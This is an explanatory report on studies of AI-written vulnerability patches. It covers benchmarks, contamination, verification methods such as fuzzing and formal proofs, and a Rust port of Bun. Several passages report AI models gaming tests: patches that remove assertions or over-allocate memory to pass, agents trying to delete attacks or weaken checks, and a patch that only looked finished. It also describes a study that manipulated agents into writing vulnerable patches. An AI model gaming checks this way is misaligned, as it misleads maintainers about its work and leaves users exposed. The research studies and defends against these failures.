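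Yu and colleagues also read all 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests. They judged 74% to be equivalent to the developers' fix, with the same function, logic and efficiency. Another 12% worked, but it was harder to see why, and 3% used more time or memory. The remaining 10%, or 172 patches, passed by evading a check. Some removed an assertion, and others set aside far more memory than the program needed instead of correcting the calculation that overran it. The researchers consider these patches incorrect even though they passed every test. Together with the 1,250 patches that failed the tests, they make up 48% of the accepted patches.

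The researchers sorted the 1,250 failures into three kinds. In 680, the patch edited the right function but broke a documented rule about how the program should behave, as the PHP patch did. Another 515 changed a different function from the one the developers changed, which the researchers take as a sign that the model missed the root cause. The remaining 55 were in the right place and followed the rules but were badly made.

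One AI patch for Python missed the root cause of a crash. A program could crash Python by deleting a list of fields that certain objects need and then creating one of those objects. The AI patch added a check for a missing value in the general-purpose function where the crash happened. The developers instead changed the code that creates the objects, so that Python refuses to build one without the list. With the AI patch, Python could still create the malformed object, and any other code that used it would have to handle the problem.

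The PVBench models are old by current standards. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran a similar comparison with newer models on 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs. With Claude Sonnet 4, 78% of patches stopped the crash and 44% passed the developers' new tests. With Claude Opus 4.7, 90% stopped the crash and 61% passed. Newer models are clearly better, but among patches that stopped the crash, 33% of Opus 4.7's still failed the new tests, compared with 44% of Sonnet 4's. These shares are only loosely comparable with PVBench's because they include a few patches that stopped the crash but broke an existing test. The study is also not independent confirmation of PVBench, since Shi and Xing worked on both. Neither study covers the strongest models now in use.

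Better information also helped more with stopping crashes than with passing tests. When Le and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 a readable program that triggered each Go bug, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. A system can therefore look much more capable on the usual measure, whether the crash stops, while producing only slightly more patches that a maintainer would want.

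All of these bugs are public, so the models may also have seen some of the official fixes during training, which would inflate the pass rates. (1Password, which makes a password manager, avoided this problem by using newly disclosed flaws.) Memorization cannot easily explain the failures, though, because a model that had recalled the official fix would have passed the developers' tests too.

### Does a good patch have to match the developers' fix?

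Both studies treat the developers' tests as the standard, but a patch can differ from the official fix and still be safe. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) examined 177 machine-written patches that people had judged correct. It found that 45 differed from the developers' code, and some of those changed the code in a different place. PVBench partly allows for this because its tests check what the program does, not how the patch is written.

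But tests of behavior can also be too narrow. The new test for one flaw in libxml2, a library that reads XML files, checks for a particular error message, and a test for Python checks for a particular type of error. In several projects, developers produce such tests by running the repaired program and recording what it prints. A patch that rejected the same malicious file just as safely, but with a different message, would fail. Yu and colleagues placed every failure in one of their three categories, none of which is for harmless differences, so their 42% probably includes some patches that a maintainer could have accepted.

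Scoring errors can also make a correct patch look like a failure. In one case from Le and colleagues, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework, and added tests for its fix, as instructed. The developers' new test belonged in the same file, so the two sets of changes conflicted and the scoring software recorded a failure. Such conflicts could affect as many as 32% of cases in a run. The researchers changed their setup to prevent them.

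It is hard to say how many of the rejected patches were acceptable, because often nobody has written down what the program should do. Wu and colleagues discuss PatchDiff, an audit of 877 AI patches for ordinary bugs. All the patches had passed their tests, but automated comparison found that 260 behaved differently from the official fix on some input. The auditors examined 77 of those by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and only four to be right despite the difference. They could not decide about the other 51.

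*CodeMechanic* (2026), which introduces another repair system, reports a smaller manual check of security patches. It classed 23 of PatchAgent's plausible patches as acceptable repairs of the reported memory error, but only five were equivalent to the developers' fix. For San2Patch, the numbers were 17 and four. Requiring equivalence would have ruled out most of the acceptable patches. However, many of those patches blocked only the reported error, while the developers' fixes also dealt with related problems.

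The official fix is not always complete either. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes inputs that trigger known flaws and crash the program. Some of these inputs also crashed the version the developers had patched. Either the fix was incomplete or the agent had triggered a different flaw nearby.

The objection has merit, so the 42% is better read as the share of accepted patches that failed the developers' tests than as the share that were dangerous. But the objection doesn't excuse patches like the one for PHP, which contradicts PHP's own description of how range() works, not just the developers' taste in code.

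### Open flaws and broken features

An attacker cares only about patches that leave a way in, and PVBench's categories do not quite separate those from the rest. The 680 patches that broke a documented rule, 23% of all those that passed the standard checks, are probably mostly like the PHP patch, which seems to have closed the hole but broken a feature.

The 515 patches in a different function are more worrying, but the location of an edit is only indirect evidence that a patch is wrong. The program may be safe if every route to the flaw passes through the function that the model changed, but otherwise an attacker can reach the flaw by another route.

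Some of the 55 badly made patches could also leave a flaw open. One was for LLVM, a set of tools that turn source code into working programs. The flaw occurred when the sum of two numbers was too large to store and wrapped around to a wrong value. The AI patch did the addition and then checked whether the result was smaller than it should be. But a C++ compiler, which translates the code into a program, may assume that this kind of overflow never happens and remove the check. The check might then be missing from the program that users run, even though a reviewer would see it in the source code.

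These two groups and the 172 patches that evaded a check total 742, or about a quarter of the patches that passed the standard checks. This is a rough estimate of how many patches might have left the underlying flaw exploitable. The real number could be much lower, because Yu and colleagues did not try to attack the patched programs. It could also be higher, if some of the patches that broke a rule also left a vulnerability.

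Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the known crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the PHP case. A site under attack might gladly give up an unusual use of range() until a better fix arrived. But broken features also harm security, because organizations that have suffered from a bad update test the next one for longer, which leaves their machines exposed in the meantime.

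A patch that passes its tests but leaves the flaw open may well be worse for defenders than one that fails its tests and is never released. The maintainer closes the report, users install the update and believe they are safe, and attackers can see from the published change which part of the program to study.

A patch can also add a new vulnerability. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) manipulated coding agents into writing patches that passed every test but contained vulnerable code. All 12 combinations of agent and model they tried were susceptible. Agents also add vulnerabilities when nobody is trying to mislead them. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) reports 44 confirmed new vulnerabilities from the agent OpenHands and four from SWE-agent under those conditions.

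## How often AI patches repair newly disclosed flaws

In most of the tests described so far, the models may have seen the official fixes during training, which researchers call contamination. Defenders need patches for flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a score that depends on recalling existing fixes is a poor predictor of how well a model will repair those flaws.

### Memory and skill

In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found contamination in the data used to train and test small repair models. Other researchers had trained these models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, holding back some pairs for testing. Because the pairs were split at random, the same or very similar examples ended up in both the training and test sets. VulRepair reproduced the official fix exactly for 18.3% of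 the test functions, and VulMaster did so for 20.5%. When Han and colleagues split the data by date and removed the overlap, the rates fell to 5.0% and 5.2%.

An exact match is a strict standard, so the researchers also ran tests on patches for 70 flaws. VulRepair fixed four of the flaws, VulMaster fixed 15, and a third model, VulAdvisor, fixed five.

Outsiders cannot run the same check on large commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training data. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how closely AI patches for 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs resembled the developers' own, ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. About 25% of the patches by three coding agents were nearly identical to the official fix. When the same models received only the vulnerable code and could not explore the rest of the program, the share was 11%.

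Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing more of the program helps a model recall the fix. But it could also help the model work out the fix, and some flaws have one obvious repair, such as adding a missing size check. The 25% is therefore only a rough estimate of how much the agents remembered.

Another way to test for memorization is to give models flaws that never appeared in public. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compares 15 real Java flaws with 41 artificial versions of them. An earlier project made the artificial flaws by altering repaired code until it failed the original exploit test in the same way as before the repair. In one case, the real fix checked a web address for dots that would let an attacker reach restricted folders, and the artificial flaw applied that check to the wrong text.

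Fourteen models, all now old, were each given only the vulnerable function and one attempt per flaw. They patched the real flaws more often than the artificial ones. They may have memorized fixes for the real flaws, or the artificial code may have misled them by containing a check that looks like a finished repair. Ten of the 41 artificial flaws came from one real flaw and seven from another, so if those two were hard to patch, they could have lowered the artificial score considerably. A patch counted as successful if it compiled and passed the exploit tests, so these are rates of plausible patches, some of which may be incorrect.

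However, a model can still do poorly on old flaws. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) asked one of Google's Gemini Flash models to repair 64 Java flaws from a collection published in 2022. The model received the code and the type of flaw, but it had no tools and could not revise its work. Of its 319 patches, 24.8% fixed the flaw and passed the project's tests, while 51.4% did neither. Another 13.2% did not compile, and 10.3% passed the tests but left the program exploitable. Only one patch fixed the flaw but broke something else.

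The median patch passed 99.9% of the tests that the human fix passed, so many of the patches counted as breaking the program probably failed only a few tests. This makes the 51.4% figure less serious than it sounds. Fixing the vulnerability was harder than keeping the program working.

Results varied widely by type of flaw. The model correctly repaired 45% of infinite loops, 40% of flaws in which a crafted XML file makes a program fetch outside data, and 15% of permission errors. None of its 40 patches for input validation flaws, where a program accepts data it should reject, was correct. A stopping condition for a loop looks much the same in any program, but which inputs are valid depends on what the program is for. Those 40 patches covered only about eight flaws, so a different selection might have given a different rate. The model also did worse on flaws that had needed larger human patches,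 but the length of the vulnerable code made no clear difference.

### Six new flaws

1Password designed its test to minimize the chance that the AI had memorized the fixes. Keith Hoodlet, who led the research, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that academic tests often use flaws that are six to 18 months old, whose solutions are usually in the training data by then. His team started work on May 20, 2026, and chose six flaws disclosed between March 26 and May 12.

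One of the six flaws was "Copy Fail", a bug in the core of the Linux operating system that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The others were in the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs. All six were serious, and the team also required each official fix to involve substantial changes across several files, functions or routes through the code.

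In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in three working modes. The model wrote a single patch in the first mode, could revise its patch after automatic checks in the second, and could explore freely in the third. The team wrote nine prompts for each flaw, which varied in detail, style and accuracy. Some gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong repair, as a mistaken colleague or scanning tool might. The two models made 6,480 attempts in total, with 20 patches for each combination.

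The official fixes were already public, so a model could simply look them up. An AI checker read the record of each attempt for signs of this, and the team excluded 400 attempts from the results. Both models then graded each of the remaining 6,080 patches, and the team averaged their grades. There were five possible outcomes:

- The patch fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered.
- The patch fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior.
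- The patch did not fix the flaw.
- The patch fixed the flaw but added a new one.
- The patch did not fix the flaw and also added a new one.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the LLM-written patches were clean fixes. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed other behavior, in some cases by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

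Most of the 53.9% failed to close at least one route to the flaw. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reported that these made up 49.3% of all patches. The paper's original figure for patches that added a vulnerability was 4.5%.

The Spring AI flaw shows how a patch can stop an attack without removing the danger. The program passed text from users to an evaluator, a component that can run the text as code. Both models often "escaped" certain characters, marking them so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. This may block the example attack, but the evaluator can still run code if an attacker finds input that the patch does not cover. The right repair is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot do anything dangerous.

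More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile in this sense. 1Password reports on its research page that 17% of all patches were robust, a figure that appears to count only the clean fixes.

Each attempt, including automatic checks, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, that comes to roughly $9.50 per clean patch. A defender would also have to pay someone to identify the clean ones, a cost 1Password did not measure.

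### What good guidance was worth

News coverage in August said the models succeeded 65.0% of the time when given accurate guidance. 1Password's own page, revised in October, lists the figure as 31%.

| Guidance in the prompt | Success rate in August coverage | Clean fixes on 1Password's revised page |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | Not given |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 15% |
| All prompts | 47% | 26.0% |

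The two columns appear to define success differently. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives an overall rate of 47%, close to the 46.1% total for clean fixes and fixes that changed other behavior. The 65.0% therefore seems to be the share of patches that closed the vulnerability, even if they changed other behavior, while the 31% counts only clean fixes. If so, accurate guidance helped the models close the vulnerability much more than it helped them write a patch that a maintainer could accept without changes.

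The figures for wrong guidance fit this explanation less well because they are almost the same in both columns. Either nearly every successful fix under wrong guidance was also clean, which would be odd, or one of the columns mixes the two measures. The drop from 65.0% to 15.2% uses a single measure, so it is better evidence of the harm from wrong guidance. Underhill reported that the models often followed bad instructions even when their own test runs contradicted them. More detailed prompts raised the wider success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

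### How far to trust the 26%

The 26% is an average over six deliberately difficult flaws, and the results varied widely among them. A maintainer cannot use it to predict how often AI will repair an ordinary missing check. Wheeler (2026) notes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an Open Source Security Foundation guide, that the study stated this limit clearly but news summaries often left it out.

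The average also includes prompts that were deliberately wrong. These are relevant to a developer who may have misdiagnosed a flaw, but they lower the score of a model that could have done better with correct information or none. The 31% figure is fairer for a careful user.

The working conditions may also have held the models back. Trail of Bits reviewed the study in September and, according to Wheeler's summary, found that some prompts forbade testing and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, but acknowledged that this is far too generous a measure of repair, for the reasons PVBench showed. 1Password now accepts that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

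The grading is a more serious weakness. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the paper's later pages, points out that the AI grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. The AI graders also treated the official fixes as correct, although the first official fix for Copy Fail contained a small counting error, which Linux developers corrected in their next change. The researchers found the same error in 248 AI patches, but the graders caught it in only 24. Counting the other 224 as harmful would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

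In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that used the right general design moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of them as clean. The post calls the study disinformation for knowingly publishing unreliable figures, but correcting both of these known errors would make the models' results worse. Other grading errors may have understated the models' performance, and nobody has published a full regrading by people.

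1Password also stood to gain from attention, since this was its new research lab's first project. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticizes the paper's arithmetic errors and thin engagement with earlier research, and says that its "peer review" was a reading by three people in the industry. The critics have connections too. 1Password's paper questions two patches from Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits is a partner, and all three of its authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so anyone can check the grades.

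According to 1Password, Anthropic responded that patch writing has outpaced verification. The company recommends judging a patch by running the repaired program, not just reading the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers given the models' current abilities.

### Other tests, and newer models

Three other tests tried to keep models from relying on remembered fixes, and all found higher success rates. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a small test of 20 flaws in Python projects, 16 of them disclosed after March 2026. Each model tried every flaw three times, with different information each time. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 50% of the tasks overall and 60% when it had the full public description of the flaw. These flaws had compact fixes, so they were easier than 1Password's, but the test allowed only 20 steps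 per attempt and gave the models no general command line. GPT-5.5 often ran out of steps without changing anything.

Other attempts produced patches that only looked finished. One flaw in JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, let some web requests skip a security check. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file but removed the wrong exemption from the check. The patch passed every test available to the model, but the flaw remained.

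Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reused the 63 flaws that experts had planted for the AI Cyber Challenge. The flaws had no official fixes online that a model could have memorized, though some resembled famous flaws. The team tested ten combinations of agents and models from February 2026 and reviewed the patches by hand. The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%, up from 52% for Claude Code with a 2025 model. Depending on the combination, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, most often because they changed or broke something the program was supposed to do.

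Shen and colleagues built a harder test from old flaws. They chose 213 flaws whose fixes were outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent could not just add a check where the program failed. They then moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and reordering steps, so the old fix no longer fit. The patched program had to run without crashing on many variations of the crashing input, give the right output on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests. The agents had no web access.

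The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases but solved only 59.2%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, a model also used in the 1Password study, solved 56.8%. The same model's score can therefore vary widely with the flaws, the prompts and the definition of success, so none of these percentages is a general repair rate for AI.

These tests partly address the complaint that 1Password tested outdated models. CyberScoop noted in August that the 1Password study had left out GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos. In the test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 58.2% of the flaws, while the older GPT-5 fixed 42.3% with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 98.1% of cases and GPT-5 in 96.2%, so a test that checked only the crash would have missed most of the improvement. None of these studies covers Mythos or the models that have since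 replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, and current systems may well have higher success rates.

The studies also don't show how well people would do, because none gave human developers the same flaws under the same conditions. The paper by Mierczuk and colleagues includes two faulty human fixes, the one for Copy Fail and another for the web server freenginx, which let a user crash the program. Two fixes that came to light because they were faulty cannot establish a rate, though flyingpenguin calls them a human success rate of "zero for two". Shen and colleagues also found that some official security fixes had not removed the underlying cause, and discarded those cases. Imperfect AI patches may therefore be closer to ordinary human work than the percentages suggest.

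Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws, 67 of which none of the agents could repair. Raising the spending limit of $5 per flaw as much as fivefold barely improved the results.

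## Stronger ways to check a patch or make it unnecessary

Many wrong patches stop the known crash and pass the existing tests. Stronger checks exist, but each still misses some mistakes.

Suppose a program keeps ten names in a table, numbered 0 to 9, and a file tells it which name to show. The program never checks the number. If the file contains 5,000, the program reads memory far outside the table, which may crash it or reveal something private. This is an out-of-bounds read. A correct patch rejects every number above 9, everywhere the program reads the table. Three wrong patches would also stop the crash:

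- A loose patch rejects numbers above 100, so the numbers from 10 to 100 still reach memory outside the table.
- A strict patch rejects numbers above 8, so nobody can look up the last name.
- A partial patch sets the right limit in one function but overlooks another function that reads the same table.

All three pass the existing tests if no test asks for the last name.

### Attacking the patched program

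The easiest improvement is variant testing, which means changing the attack and trying it again on the patched software. It would have helped plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016 its developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. Their fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path, but it compared only the characters. If the folder was called "target", a file bound for a neighboring folder, "target_EVIL", passed the check. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later, according to Iranmanesh and colleagues.

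The P2Patch system looks for gaps in a patch before anyone accepts it. One AI agent attacks the program and another repairs it. The attacking agent then gets the repaired program and looks for another way to exploit the same weakness, for up to four rounds. The final patch must block every attack that worked. Ordinary software runs the attacks and judges the results, so neither agent can declare its own success. That software also reverses any attempt by the attacking agent to weaken the program or by the repairing agent to delete the attacks.

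The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. Some of these attacks may have been the original in a different form, so the share that used a new route could be lower.

To score the final patches, the researchers wrote separate attacks by hand and hid them from the agents. Patches from a single attempt by the same model, without the attack loop, blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks. P2Patch raised the average to 84.7% and blocked every such attack for 76 flaws, up from 65. For 40 of the flaws, the researchers also had attacks that still worked after the official fix. P2Patch blocked 62.5% of those, up from 42.1%.

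The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which is still far less than an hour of a maintainer's time costs. These results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With GLM 5.2, P2Patch blocked 92.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, but the researchers did not test GLM 5.2 without the loop, so it is unclear how much the loop helps a better model.

In the example, a variant with the number 50 would expose the flaw in the loose patch. An agent that read the code might also find the function that the partial patch doesn't cover. No attack would expose the flaw in the strict patch, because it blocks them all.

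A fuzzer can try far more variants than an agent, though it makes less use of how the program works. It needs a harness (a small program that passes each input to the code under test) and usually a sanitizer. Fuzzing mainly takes computing time, plus the work of writing a harness if the project has none. Starting from the original file, a fuzzer would probably expose the loose patch quickly. It would expose the partial patch only if the harness called the overlooked function, and it would miss the strict patch, which causes an error message rather than a crash. Wang and colleagues consider fuzzing around the original input a stronger safeguard than replaying it, but fuzzing can also miss a flaw that can be reached another way.

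### Comparing old and new behavior

To check whether a patch has broken something, developers can run the old and new versions of the program on the same harmless inputs and look for differences. Testing with attacks cannot reveal this kind of damage, but the comparison can because the vulnerable version usually handles ordinary inputs correctly. This form of differential testing requires no official fix or new tests.

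*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, software for smart cards. OpenSC turned part of a name into a number and used it as a position in a table without checking that the position existed. The official fix added an upper limit. A wrong patch also added a limit, but it checked the result of the conversion incorrectly and rejected every name that converted successfully. This patch blocked the attack and passed the project's tests, but it broke the feature. Running both versions on any valid name reveals the problem, because the old version creates a file and the patched one does not.

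Sarker and Lahiri tested this on 134 correct patches for memory flaws and 251 wrong ones that stopped the known crash. They made the wrong patches by altering official fixes, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed harmless inputs likely to reveal a difference in behavior. Running the patched programs on these inputs and watching only for crashes or build failures caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the programs' behavior with the old versions' behavior caught 64%.

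The choice of inputs mattered greatly. Randomly changing the crashing input, without a model's help, caught only 10% of the wrong patches.

The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Sometimes the tool was wrong, but developers also change behavior deliberately. For example, one official OpenSC fix made the program stop after an error it had previously ignored, and the comparison flagged the change. Somebody has to decide whether each difference is intended, and the PatchDiff auditors often could not. Wu and colleagues report that the auditors' comparison with the official fixes flagged 215 patches that the developers' full set of tests had not caught.

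In the table of names example, comparison catches the strict patch as soon as somebody asks for the last name, but it misses the loose and partial patches, which behave normally on every legitimate number. Variant testing catches those two but misses the strict patch, so a developer needs both checks.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model reads the patch and the surrounding code and looks for mistakes. It could catch all three wrong patches in the example, since their mistakes are visible in the code. It could also miss any of them, so its approval doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct.

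Sarker and Lahiri tested this on the same patches by having the model predict differences without running either program. It caught 79% of the wrong patches and flagged 19% of the correct ones, slightly better overall than running the programs. But when they turned its predictions into harmless inputs and ran the programs on them, only about 65% of the predictions produced a visible difference. Some of the others may still have been right, since the tool recorded only part of each program's behavior.

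By a rough estimate, discarding every patch the model flags would cut the share of wrong patches from 42%, the rate in PVBench, to about 16%. Using the comparison that runs both programs instead would cut it to about 24%. Either way, the developer would also lose nearly a fifth of the good patches or have to examine the flagged ones by hand. Real AI mistakes may be harder to spot than the altered fixes in this experiment, so the benefit could be smaller.

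Developers can make the reviewer more independent by withholding the first model's reasoning. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes doing this for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Two copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the changed code and an instruction to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code that had compiled without errors freed a piece of memory that another component was still using and would later free again.

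Even separate models can miss the same problems, as the AI graders in 1Password's study did, so human review remains useful. When P2Patch ran with the model GPT-5.6-luna, human reviewers rejected 26 patches that had passed every automatic check.

### Proving that a flaw is gone

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a statement about a program is true for every input the statement covers. It requires the program, a model of the machine that runs it, and a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

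Language models are well suited to writing such proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Proofs give defenders a clear signal of success, like the one attackers already get from a working exploit.

Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for most projects. The best-known exception is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

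In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, so they had fuzzing harnesses, which the team used as specifications. The proofs cover every input within a set limit, including those a fuzzer might not have time to try.

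According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of 239 harnesses that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time) compiled for RISC-V chips and running on a mathematical model of Linux. They do not cover library code that the harness never calls.

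The proofs run to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

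This work is much larger in scale than seL4, but most of the new proofs establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while most of the new ones show only that a program won't crash, and it could still give wrong answers. Some harnesses check more. For example, a compression harness may compress data, decompress it and confirm that the result matches the original, and the proof then covers that too. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard.

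In the example, a proof would fail for the loose patch, because the proof has to cover every number from 10 to 100. A proof that the program never crashes would succeed for the strict patch, because refusing to show a name is not a crash. It would also succeed for the partial patch if the harness never called the overlooked function. To rule out all three patches, the specification would have to cover both functions and state which name belongs to each number.

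*Pre-QED* (2026) explains that people have to trust the harness, the model of the chip and Linux, the proof checker, and the computer the checker runs on. If these are right, almost nobody needs to read the 600,000 lines of proof. But the paper questions whether harnesses written for fuzzing are good specifications, and it says the cost of generating proofs has to come down.

The compiler cannot undermine a proof about compiled code, whereas a proof about source code might not reveal a problem like the one in the LLVM patch. But a proof about compiled code applies only to one compiled version for one type of chip. x86 chips are far more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program. A new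 release of a program generally needs a new proof, so a library that changes every month would need one every month.

As models take over the proofs, people spend more of their effort deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) calls this the new bottleneck. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to check a cryptography paper. Most of the human work went into the definitions and statements. People reviewed these over dozens of rounds because a proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For a full cryptographic protocol, this review can mean reading a thousand lines. The team still found it much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

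Formal verification can find bugs that a reviewing model misses. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formally verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

A proof can also be valid while its model of the machine is wrong. *Keel* (2026) describes a proved component for the Linux kernel. To test the proof's assumptions about the compiler and memory, its developers ran the component on about 64 million altered inputs, and it never crashed. The same fuzzing found five bugs in an alternative component, two of which the developers found in no other way. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but puts little trust in the label "formally verified" because people use it to mean very different things.

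### Moving to a memory-safe language

Developers can also make many patches unnecessary by rewriting a program in a memory-safe language. C and C++ programmers largely have to keep track of memory themselves. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, and a running Rust program checks each position in a table before reading it. If the example program were in Rust, the number 5,000 would make it stop instead of reading private memory, even without a patch. An attacker could still use this flaw to shut the program down, which matters for a server, but not to steal data.

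Rewriting a large program used to take too long for most projects to consider. Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that also leaves most memory management to the programmer. Bun's creator, Sumner, estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no time for other fixes. Sumner ported it to Rust in 11 days using up to 64 copies of Claude at once, for about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, but the new version is in use.

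Bun was also an unusually good candidate for a port. Its tests, which contain more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without being translated. The port had to pass all of them on every supported system. Developers porting a library with few tests would get much less warning of mistakes.

Some flaws remain after such a port. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is again responsible for some of the memory rules. Bun also still relies on C and C++ libraries to run JavaScript, encrypt connections and store data, and a memory flaw in any of them is as dangerous as before.

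A faithful translation also copies the original's mistakes. One old error let Bun go one place past the end of a table. The Rust version checked for this and stopped, whereas the Zig version on Mac and Linux would have written outside the table. Zig can perform the same check, but Bun had used it only on Windows.

The port also introduced regressions. Sumner counted 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one case, the code did necessary work inside a check. Zig always ran that work, but Rust removed the whole line from the version users receive, which broke part of Bun's development server. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release.

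Memory safety doesn't prevent flaws in a program's logic. The flaws in plexus-utils and Spring AI, for example, were in code written in Java, which is a memory-safe language.

Nobody could carefully read Bun's million new lines of code before accepting them. Sumner read a lot of the old and new code side by side, and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences. After the port, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code, around the clock. The fuzzer has run them 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

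Anthropic could adopt the new Bun quickly because the company also makes Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Other rewritten or verified software may struggle to find users. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor lists missing tools, cost and lack of adoption as barriers to verified software, and expects AI to reduce the cost while organizational inertia persists. The same is likely true of ports. A maintainer who does not know Rust would have to learn it or hand the project to someone who does. A port, like a patch, protects only the products and machines that use it.

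## What AI-generated bug reports did to open-source maintainers

Before a maintainer can use a patch, someone has to decide whether the flaw it is meant to fix is real. AI has made flaws much easier to report, but triage still takes people who know the project well. The most detailed record of the effects comes from curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on the reports the project receives and how the team judges them.

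### Invented flaws

In October 2023, the day before curl released its fix for the SOCKS5 heap overflow, someone warned the project that the code changes were already online. The warning was false, but a real leak would have given attackers a head start on a serious flaw. Stenberg later listed the report as an early case of "AI slop", the common name for unchecked AI output. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, he pointed out that a well-written false report takes longer to dismiss than a clumsy one.

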